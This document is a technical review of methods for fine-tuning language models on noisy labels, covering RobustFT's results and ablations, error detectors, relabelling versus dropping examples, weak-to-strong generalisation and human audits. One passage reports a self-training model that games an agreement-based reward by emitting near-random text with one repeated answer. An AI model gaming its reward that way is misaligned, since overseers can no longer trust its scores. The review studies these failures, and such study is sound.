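In its published tests, RobustFT almost never made a model worse than it was before fine-tuning, whereas plain fine-tuning often did. It also beat the untuned model, though usually by only a few points. Most of that gain seems to come from choosing which labels to train on, and little from the retrieved examples. The paper's main results don't show whether relabelling flagged examples is better than dropping them.

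### RobustFT and its rivals

Luo and colleagues tested RobustFT on the same three models, five datasets and three noise rates as plain fine-tuning. The "untuned" Llama-3.1 8B in these tests is the Instruct version, according to the instructions published with their code, so Meta had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions.

Three of the rival methods also try to handle wrong labels. SelfLabel gets the same score at every noise rate, so it presumably ignores the given labels and trains the model on its own answers. SelfSelect uses the model to identify wrong labels without RobustFT's panel, and presumably trains on the rest. NoiseAL, the earlier method, uses two small models to sort the examples and a large one to relabel the suspect examples. The table gives Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU and on FPB, the financial sentiment dataset.

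| Method | MMLU, 30% noise | 50% | 70% | FPB, 30% noise | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| SelfLabel | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| SelfSelect | 59.1 | 53.4 | 44.0 | 79.8 | 58.4 | 32.0 |
| NoiseAL | 66.3 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 81.1 | 78.5 | 72.8 |
| RobustFT | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 84.4 | 80.5 | 76.2 |

RobustFT had the best score in 13 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise rate for this model. SelfLabel, which discards every label and trains the model on its own answers, had the best score in the other two, FPB at 50% and 70% noise. On FPB at 30% noise, SelfLabel gained 7.3 points and RobustFT gained 8.9. A model can't learn new facts about finance from its own answers, so some of SelfLabel's gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form.

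RobustFT beat NoiseAL by 2.6 points on average. The lead was widest on Drop, at 3.5 to 5.8 points, perhaps because Drop has no fixed list of answers and NoiseAL is a classification method.

SelfSelect scored higher than plain fine-tuning in nine of the fifteen combinations, lower in five and the same in one, and its average was 2 points higher. It did much worse than RobustFT, but it did detect some noise. Luo and colleagues write that SelfSelect did worse than plain fine-tuning, and conclude that language models have little inherent ability to detect noise, but their own figures don't support either claim.

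The paper also includes Hermes-3 and Tulu-3, two versions of Llama-3.1 8B fine-tuned on other instruction data. They scored 65.5 and 55.7 on MMLU, and both did far worse than the untuned model on FPB. These results suggest that general instruction data can't replace training on the task, but they don't test methods for handling wrong labels.

### Better than plain fine-tuning, or better than no fine-tuning?

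With Llama-3.1 8B, RobustFT beat plain fine-tuning by an average of 22 points and the untuned model by 2.9. The lead over plain fine-tuning is large mainly because plain fine-tuning does badly. On MMLU, that lead grew from 8.7 points at 30% noise to 30.3 at 70%, although RobustFT's score fell slightly.

RobustFT beat plain fine-tuning in all 45 comparisons across the three models. Its average gain over the untuned model was 7.8 points for Llama-3.2 3B, 2.9 for Llama-3.1 8B and 1.9 for Gemma-2 9B. Llama-3.2 3B gained most on FPB, where it started at only 39.9. A developer can use the untuned model without further training, so the gains over that model are the ones that matter when deciding whether to fine-tune on noisy data at all.

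Neither comparison shows how much of the harm RobustFT undid, because the main results don't include the score after training on clean labels. Ghiasvand and colleagues included a clean-label score in their tests of *REALM*, the method that estimates each annotator's reliability. On personal attacks, with one real crowd label per comment, *REALM* recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that plain fine-tuning had lost.

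The closest substitute for a clean-label score in RobustFT's tests is 96.2 on FPB, from the SemiEvol experiment, where the labels were correct. If clean labels would have given the same score in RobustFT's tests, then plain fine-tuning at 30% noise lost 16.5 points, and RobustFT recovered 4.7 of them, or 28%. At 70% noise, it recovered about two thirds of a much larger loss. These figures are rough because the two set-ups differ.

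On MMLU, the labelled fifth of the data raised SemiEvol's score by only 1.5 points, so RobustFT's 2.9-point gain may be close to what clean labels would give. The claim that RobustFT recovers most of the loss is therefore plausible for MMLU but doubtful for FPB at 30% noise.

RobustFT's MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points between 30% and 70% noise, although the share of correct labels fell from 70% to 30%. If the model had been learning much from the correct labels, losing more than half of them should have lowered the score more. The PubMedQA result is even clearer. Its questions have three possible answers, so if the errors are spread evenly, at 70% noise the right answer is the label 30% of the time and each wrong answer 35%. RobustFT still scored 75.0, which must be due mainly to knowledge the model already had. On FPB its score fell by 8.2 points, so the labels probably mattered more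 there.

### Removing one step at a time

Luo and colleagues removed each step in turn and fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B again to see which steps matter. In the table, "selection" means the confidence filter on the new labels.

| Version | MMLU, 30% noise | 50% | 70% | ARC, 30% noise | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RobustFT | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| Without the Checker | 65.3 | 65.0 | 64.9 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
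| Without selection | 65.7 | 65.1 | 64.6 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Without the reasoned prediction | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Without retrieval | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Without the Review agent | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.0 |

On MMLU at 30% noise, removing the Checker lowered the score by 2.9 points, which is the whole gain over the untuned model. Removing selection lowered it by 2.5 points, removing retrieval by half a point, and removing the Review agent by 0.2. So detection and filtering account for most of the gain, and the pattern is much the same in the other columns.

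The paper doesn't explain what happens to the labels without the Checker. This version can't simply have trained on the raw labels, because it scored 64.9 at 70% noise, while plain fine-tuning scored 37.3. Most likely, it treated every example as flagged and relabelled them all. That would make it similar to SelfLabel, which also scored close to the untuned model.

If the Checker is strict, the accepted examples contain only answers the model already had. They can still help because an answer that matches the label is more likely to be right. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 30% random noise, the model was right on 65% of all questions but on 93% of those where its answer matched the label. Under this reading, RobustFT trains the model on its own answers and uses the noisy labels to choose the better ones.

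The version without selection keeps all the new labels, and its MMLU score at 30% noise is only 0.4 points above the untuned model's. Adding back the less confident half of the labels cancelled most of the benefit, so many of them were probably wrong.

The losses from removing each step add up to 6.9 points, more than the total gain of 2.9, so they don't measure what each step contributes separately. The steps depend on one another. For example, selection scores the answer that the model gives with retrieved examples in the prompt, and the paper's main text doesn't explain what replaced this answer when retrieval was removed.

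Differences as small as those for retrieval and the Review agent could also be due to chance. Even on all 14,042 MMLU test questions, a score near 68% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces this uncertainty somewhat, and both steps helped in all six columns. However, the table doesn't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs, and noisy labels can make them vary widely.

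Luo and colleagues tested the trained model's stability by having GPT-4o reword the instructions and running five tests on the reworded versions. RobustFT's scores varied only slightly more at higher noise rates. This shows that the trained model tolerates new wording, but not that retraining it would give the same result.

They also found that RobustFT's models had lower perplexity than the untuned model, and described their predictions as "more confident and reliable". Lower perplexity shows that the models are more confident, but not that they are more reliable. RobustFT trains a model on labels that mostly match its own answers and on new labels chosen for high confidence, so the model should become more confident even where it is wrong.

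### Two figures that don't fit

RobustFT has two different scores on FPB with Llama-3.1 8B at 70% noise, 76.2 in the comparison of methods and 73.2 in the comparison of models. The untuned model scores 75.5, so RobustFT improved on it only if the higher score is correct. The percentages printed below the first table don't show which score is correct, because the 0.9% gain over the untuned model fits 76.2, while the 110% gain over plain fine-tuning fits 73.2. A score of 76.2 would make the second gain 118%.

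Gemma-2 9B's results on the same dataset are also odd. RobustFT scored 91.8 at 30% noise, 80.8 at 50% and 87.7 at 70%. The score at 50% noise is below the untuned model's 83.1, and there is no obvious reason why more wrong labels should then raise accuracy by 7 points. An unstable training run or a misprint could explain these results.

### What RobustFT's tests leave out

The main results don't include a model trained only on the accepted examples, with the flagged ones dropped. In the closest test, Luo and colleagues varied the share of new labels they kept from 30% to 70% on MMLU and got the best results at 40% to 50%. Since keeping 40% worked better than keeping 30%, some of the new labels seem to have been useful. This is the paper's best evidence for relabelling, but the test didn't try keeping none of the new labels. The paper also mentions no separate data for choosing settings, so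 the default of 50% may have been picked using the same test questions as the final score.

Luo and colleagues also added all the errors deliberately. They did not test long free-text responses, although open-ended text was a central reason for developing RobustFT.

The main text also doesn't report how much compute the extra model calls use. RobustFT needs at least four generations for every example and two more for each flagged one. For the 1,000 questions in the earlier example, 510 of which were flagged, it needs about 5,000 generations before training starts, and the Checker may add another 1,000. That might be manageable for a few thousand short questions, but a large set of long responses would take a lot of compute.

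Other researchers would also have trouble checking some of the baselines. Luo and colleagues' project description lists separate scripts for RobustFT, SelfSelect and SelfRAG (which retrieves examples from the noisy data), but none named for SelfLabel or NoiseAL. An independent rerun of RobustFT would help, but later studies of noisy labels don't seem to include one. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite RobustFT but don't use it as a baseline, because *REALM* uses annotator identities while RobustFT judges individual examples.

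### Detectors on injected and natural errors

High detection scores on injected errors are common. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) introduced Delora, which adds two LoRA modules to the same model. Training lets the "clean" module change freely at first and restricts it later, and does the reverse for the "noisy" module. Since networks usually learn correct labels before wrong ones, the clean module should learn the correct labels and the noisy module the errors. Delora accepts a label if its loss is lower under the clean module than under the noisy one. GPT-4o then relabels the rest with accepted examples in its prompt, much as RobustFT does with its own model.

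On Trec, the dataset of questions sorted by type, Delora's precision was above 99% and its recall between 95% and 98% when 20% or 40% of the labels were changed. These results are less impressive given how Yuan and colleagues trained the detector. They used labels that GPT-4o agreed with as correct examples and randomly changed labels as wrong ones, so the training errors were artificial and much like those in the test.

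The method that selects examples by small loss was also a weak baseline, with precision of 81% at 20% random noise and 60% at 40%. If precision here means the share of examples selected as clean that are correctly labelled, accepting every example would have given about the same results, 80% and 60%.

Natural labelling errors can be much harder to find than random ones. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding* (2023) tested TracIn, which estimates how much each training example influences the model, on several kinds of program data. With a small network and random errors in 10% to 50% of the labels, TracIn's F1 score for detecting the errors ranged from 67 to 86. On labels that people had checked in Devign, a dataset for finding vulnerable code, one version of TracIn scored 35. Two thirds of the examples it flagged were correctly labelled, and it missed nearly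 two thirds of the errors. The two tests may have used different tasks and models, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap.

The same study, *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, suggests that large pretrained models have little to gain from noise handling. They were highly robust to label noise, and the methods designed for it helped them only slightly. Label noise did hurt small models trained from scratch, and they benefited from the methods. In RobustFT's experiments, by contrast, plain fine-tuning severely harmed even the largest model. Its noise rates were higher, and its short answer labels gave the models little else to learn from.

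### Dropping against relabelling

Several methods work without relabelling. *MANTRA* drops code examples whose losses stay high and, unlike RobustFT, was compared with training on clean labels. On classifying code changes with 15% label noise, it regained between 1% and 90% of the lost F1 for four of the five models, and slightly more than all of it for the fifth, CodeLlama. Not all of this comes from dropping examples, because *MANTRA* also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Zhao and colleagues credit dropout with keeping Qwen from fitting false patterns.

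In April 2026, researchers presented another drop-only method at ICSE, a software engineering conference. It is also called RobustFT but is unrelated to Luo and colleagues' method. It fine-tunes a code model once and tracks the path that the model's internal representation of each example takes during training. Mislabelled examples tend to have much longer paths than correct ones, perhaps because their representations start near those of similar examples and then have to move to fit the wrong label. The method removes the examples with long paths and restarts fine-tuning on the rest.

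The researchers tested it on 36 combinations of model, dataset and noise, and report that it beat five other methods at finding wrong labels and at improving the final model. It needs no panel or second answer to the question, but it needs an extra round of training. These results support detecting mislabelled examples and dropping them, so they shouldn't count as evidence for the relabelling in the other RobustFT.

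Two studies compare dropping with relabelling more directly, with conflicting results. Dropping worked better in the tests by Das and colleagues, but their relabelling method kept every prediction, however doubtful, whereas RobustFT discards the less confident half.

Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers on data relabelled by their method, CANOLA. In the noisiest settings, these classifiers beat four methods that train directly on the noisy data by 8% to 67%. One of the four, Co-Teaching, works much like dropping examples. It trains two networks side by side, and in each small batch each network picks the examples with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. But CANOLA and Co-Teaching also find errors differently, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of relabelling. That would require an experiment that compares dropping and relabelling on the same set of flagged examples.

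Their measurements of label quality are easier to interpret. They had automatic tools label two text collections whose correct labels were known, and counted the wrong labels before and after correction. The collections were AG News, which has news articles on four topics, and Yahoo! Answers, which has questions on ten. DOCTA flags a label that disagrees with most of its neighbours and replaces it with their majority label. SiDyP also starts from the neighbours' labels but refines them with another network. SELC uses the model's own predictions from early in training. The figures are percentages of wrong labels.

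| Text | Source of the labels | Before | DOCTA | SiDyP | SELC | CANOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Language model | 19.0 | 22.1 | 29.9 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| AG News | Small classifier | 12.3 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| AG News | Spread from similar texts | 16.0 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 15.3 | 10.7 |
| AG News | Combined rules | 44.1 | 33.6 | 29.8 | 34.5 | 16.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Language model | 40.0 | 48.4 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 35.9 |
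| Yahoo! Answers | Small classifier | 47.1 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 45.6 | 42.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Spread from similar texts | 55.9 | 52.3 | 49.6 | 49.3 | 42.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Combined rules | 78.3 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 | 68.0 |

Labels from a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, were the hardest to correct. Both methods that use neighbours made them worse on both collections, and SELC made no real difference. CANOLA removed only 14% of the errors on AG News and 10% on Yahoo! Answers. It removed 63% of the errors on AG News when the labels came from combined rules.

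Nguyen and colleagues explain that neighbours can spread wrong labels instead of repairing them. RobustFT carries the same risk because it puts neighbours' labels in the prompt. In the same tests, DOCTA reduced the language model's errors on all three image collections, so the problem may be worse with text.

Relabelling can make a correct label wrong, as happened in one of those collections, a set of aerial photographs. The annotating model had correctly labelled a picture as a meadow, but the picture looks like a forest. Every correction method flagged the label at first. DOCTA, SELC and SiDyP changed it to "forest", while CANOLA eventually returned to "meadow". Changing the label to "forest" added a wrong example, whereas dropping the picture would only have lost a correct one.

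The case for relabelling is stronger when examples are scarce. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 16 experiments that fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on trajectories, which are records of the steps a code agent takes to solve a programming task. Doubling the number of trajectories from 500 to 1,000 lowered the loss by about 12.7%, while choosing the best trajectories instead of random ones lowered it by less than 1%. With 2,000 trajectories, choosing the best ones gave a 3.6% advantage.

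Quality in that study meant efficiency and style, so the trajectories that scored badly weren't necessarily wrong. Removing false labels should help more than removing clumsy solutions. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that annotation quality matters far more than quantity. Still, dropping every flagged example can hurt training when a panel flags about half the data, as it did in the earlier example. Whether relabelling does better depends on how many of the new labels are right, which Luo and colleagues don't report in their main results.

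## What is lost when a model overrules the labels?

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 245 of the 510 labels that the panel flagged were right. The harm done by overruling a flagged label depends on why the model's answer differs from it. The model may not have learned the fact, or the question may have no single right answer. Sometimes the model's answer is better than the annotator's, and the label should be overruled.

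### Facts the model hasn't learned

Developers often fine-tune a model on examples that teach it something it doesn't know, such as the side effects of a new drug. A detector that compares labels with the model's own answers will flag those examples. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, give an idea of how many there can be. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S simple factual questions from a collection called EntityQuestions, using ten different prompts for each question. For each prompt, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples. For 36% of the facts, the model never gave the right answer. For another 17%, the right answer appeared only among the random samples.

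A panel built from the model's top answers would therefore flag at least 53% of these labels even if all of them were right. For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model gave answers such as Louisiana and New Mexico. The label is Hubbard County, which relabelling could easily replace with Louisiana.

The main argument for leaving such examples out, from the same study, is that learning unfamiliar facts can make a model worse at recalling familiar ones. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one type of fact at a time. They measured its accuracy when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, and again after 50 epochs. The last two columns cover only test questions that the original model always got right.

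| Facts in the training set | All questions, at peak | All questions, 50 epochs | Familiar questions, at peak | Familiar questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model failed on nearly half of the questions it had once always answered correctly. Stopping early prevented most of this loss, but mainly because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then, so early stopping is of little use to a developer who wants the model to learn them.

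The second row is a problem for detectors because the best scores came from facts that the model gets right only some of the time, and a strict panel would flag many of those facts.

Later work suggests that a model can learn new facts without forgetting so many old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other familiar facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained it on known facts only, accuracy stayed at about 96%. They then added a penalty to the usual loss:

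$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, saved after one epoch on the known facts. The KL term measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This method, called self-distillation, reduced the drop from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many of the new facts.

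Kaplan and colleagues trace the forgetting to interference between similar names. When a model learned that the invented city "Bergadena" is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting.

These experiments used correct labels. A wrong label is also a new fact to the model, so a method that keeps new facts will presumably keep errors too. Self-distillation reduces the harm from keeping unfamiliar examples, but it doesn't identify the wrong ones.

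The harm from training on new facts also depends on what else is in the training set. Dang, Hu and colleagues invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject for *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). When every training example about one of these attributes was new to the model, its accuracy on familiar facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did serious harm if the training set had no familiar facts of the same type. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training undid much of the damage.

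In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for removing unfamiliar facts. They split 3,468 human-written responses into single claims and tested whether the base model Qwen3-4B could recall each one. For every claim, they wrote five questions and sampled two answers to each. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed, and the researchers used another model to rewrite the responses without the rest. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on different versions of the data and had it write 500 short biographies.

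| Training responses | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Written by the base model itself | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Original, without unknown claims | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Removing unknown claims made the model much more accurate when it answered, but it refused half of the requests and gave half as many true claims. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had written falsehoods. The tradeoff is therefore good for many uses, but poor if the training was meant to teach the removed claims.

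In the middle row, replacing people's responses to factual requests with the model's own did not reduce false claims. Concern about hallucination is therefore a reason to drop examples with unfamiliar facts, but not to relabel them with the model's answers.

### Labels that record a judgement

Whether a comment is toxic depends partly on who reads it. Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment toxic and four do not. If the training set keeps all ten labels, the ordinary loss pushes the model towards a 60% probability of "toxic". Replacing the labels with the majority vote raises that target to 100%. If a panel answers "toxic", the other four labels are flagged as errors, and relabelling them also raises the target to 100%.

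Ghiasvand and colleagues cite several studies that treat such disagreement as information worth keeping. In one, Davani and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict each annotator's label separately and got better results than with a majority vote. In another, Gordon and colleagues (2022) introduced "jury learning", which lets a developer choose whose views the model should reflect.

*REALM*, Ghiasvand and colleagues' own method, aims instead to recover a single reference answer, so it can treat principled disagreement as guessing. An annotator who consistently applies a stricter standard than the majority might agree with the model on only half of the comments. With three classes, *REALM* would give this careful annotator a reliability $\beta$ of about $(3 \times 0.5 - 1)/2 = 0.25$, the value for someone who guesses three times out of four.

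There is also a good case for recovering one answer, because a moderation system has to either remove a comment or leave it up, and because some disagreement comes from bad work. In the personal-attacks dataset, crowd workers' agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would give about 50%, so the workers near 9% had probably misread the instructions or reversed the options, and it would be a mistake to keep their labels as a minority view.

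*REALM*'s higher accuracy on toxic comments doesn't show whether minority views were preserved. The test scores a model against one reference answer per comment, so a model that had lost every minority view could still get a perfect score.

The model's confidence is also a poor guide to which questions have a single answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to maths problems with political value statements. A good method would score the solutions as clearly true or false and the political statements in between. Every method they tested without correct labels for the task scored the political statements about as confidently as the maths. A confidence filter like RobustFT's could therefore accept a contested judgement as readily as a maths solution, so the developer has to decide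 in advance which questions have one right answer.

### When the model knows more than the annotator

If the model is better at the task than the people labelling it, overruling them should improve the data. Researchers study this by having a weak model stand in for the people. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced the approach and found that strong models fine-tuned on a weak model's labels usually did better than the weak model. In its best-known result, GPT-4 was fine-tuned on labels from a GPT-2-level model, with an extra loss term that favoured GPT-4's own answers when they differed from the labels. It came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weak model but below what GPT-4 could do.

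The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60% and training on correct labels would give 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that 0.23 was the best PGR two researchers reached after a week of tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences. The team then gave the problem to nine Claude agents, with a teacher of 0.5 billion weights and a student of 4 billion. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days.

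The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the correct labels did guide their search. A developer with only noisy labels has no such score. One of the agents' better methods failed to transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 and production data, where its 0.5-point gain was within the noise. The method weighs each weak label against the strong model's own prediction, and on the production data those predictions carried too little signal to correct many labels.

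*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows theoretically that the student can't do well if the teacher is too poor, and that long training makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, go further and ignore the given labels entirely. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels that makes most sense to the model as a whole. It gives each set $D$ the score

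$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label. ICM starts from about eight random labels, then labels one example at a time and fixes contradictions along the way. It always keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps the search escape a bad start.

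Llama models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did almost as well as those trained on correct labels. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% at judging solutions to school maths problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% at judging answers to questions about common misconceptions. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, models trained on ICM's labels, which ignore the human labels, scored 68.0%, while models trained on crowd workers' labels scored 65.5%.

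ICM can only elicit concepts the model already has. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this with an invented reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Nothing in the poems reveals that preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model could likewise have no way to infer a company's own rules for classifying customer complaints.

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reran ICM on the preference data using the published code. The accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. They also found that the consistency rule for the misconceptions dataset relied on the correct labels, which may have inflated the 90.9%. Simpler methods, such as feeding the model's predictions back into its prompt as examples, did nearly as well as ICM on small training sets. But with over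 ten times as much data, training on correct labels gained about 10 more points, while the label-free methods they tested mostly gained nothing.

A model may also label a different property from the one the developer intended. Canavan and colleagues used statements by politicians that had both a truth rating and a political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. The labels were consistent and looked sensible, so only a comparison with the truth ratings revealed the error.

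### Relabelling again and again

RobustFT relabels once. Repeating the process with the improved model would train that model on its own mistakes as well as its own corrections.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in reinforcement learning in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each maths problem 32 times, and the most common answer served as the label. If 18 attempts give the same wrong answer and 14 give the right one, the wrong attempts get a reward of 1 and the right ones get 0. Training compares each reward with the average of 0.56, so it pushes the wrong answer up by 0.44 and the right one down by 0.56, which makes the wrong answer more common in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop and reports that wrong majorities become much more frequent as problems get harder.

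On two of three training sets, the model's best scores matched those from training on correct answers. On the third and hardest, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its reward rose sharply at the same time, because the reward was based on agreement among 32 answers, which were now identical.

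Similar failures occur in supervised fine-tuning. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) used a small model that reads images and text to label products, taking the majority vote of seven attempts. It then trained the model on those labels and repeated the process. Accuracy fell, probably because the seven attempts were so alike that the vote only confirmed early mistakes. In Shrivastava and colleagues' tests on large training sets, some methods that generated new labels between training steps collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within two epochs, on tasks where guessing gives about 50%. Generating the labels once and training on that fixed set avoided the collapse.

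Repeating the correction also seems to bring little benefit. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* describes a correction loop that usually settles after two to four rounds, with 83% to 98% of all changes made in the first. A developer who stops after one round would lose few corrections and avoid most of the risk.

Methods that repeat the relabelling need something the model can't rewrite. In *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026), a small set of verified examples serves this purpose and keeps errors from growing between rounds. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* instead replaces a label only with an answer that has become steadily more common and stayed the majority answer over earlier rounds. A wrong answer that comes from a shared misconception could also meet both conditions.

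### Checking with a human audit

All of these failures can look like success from the inside, since the labels agree with one another and the model is confident. A developer can find out by having people check a random sample. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ sampled labels is wrong, the 95% interval for the true share is roughly

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If 7 of 100 accepted examples are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 12%, a margin of 5 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so checking 400 examples halves it to 2.5 points. A hundred examples are enough to distinguish the earlier panel's best case (7% wrong) from its worst (22%), but distinguishing 18% from 22% would take well over a thousand.

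Accepted and flagged examples need separate samples because errors among the accepted examples show how far the developer can trust the reference set, while correct labels among the flagged ones show how much good data relabelling puts at risk. A mixed sample can also include too few examples from the smaller group. If a detector flags 500 of 10,000 examples, a random sample of 200 will contain only about 10 flagged ones. If half of those have correct labels, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 31 percentage points. With a sample of 100 from each group, it would be about 10 points.

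Suppose the two samples show that 50% of the flagged labels and 2% of the accepted ones are wrong. That suggests 250 errors among the 500 flagged examples and 190 among the 9,500 accepted, so the detector has missed 43% of the errors. But the 2% is a very rough estimate, because it comes from only 2 errors in 100 labels. The simple formula for a confidence interval is unreliable so close to zero. The Wilson interval, which works better there, runs from 0.6% to 7%, so the number of missed errors could be between about 50 and 670. When a detector flags few examples, most of the labels checked should be accepted ones.

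The auditor can judge the old and new labels of each flagged example together. If relabelling corrects 35 of 100 audited labels and replaces 15 correct labels with wrong ones, it gains 20 correct labels per 100, give or take 13. This compares relabelling only with keeping the old labels. To compare it with dropping the flagged examples, the developer also needs to know how many of the new labels are right.

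Auditors should not know which group an example comes from or which answer the model gave, since either could sway them. They also need a source to check against, because another language model asked about Benedict might just answer Louisiana again. Errors often cluster by topic, so an overall rate of 7% can hide a topic where half the labels are wrong, and important topics should be sampled separately. For judgements such as toxicity, several people should check each example and be able to choose "no single right answer" as a verdict. Otherwise auditors will count a reasonable minority view as an error, as the panel did.
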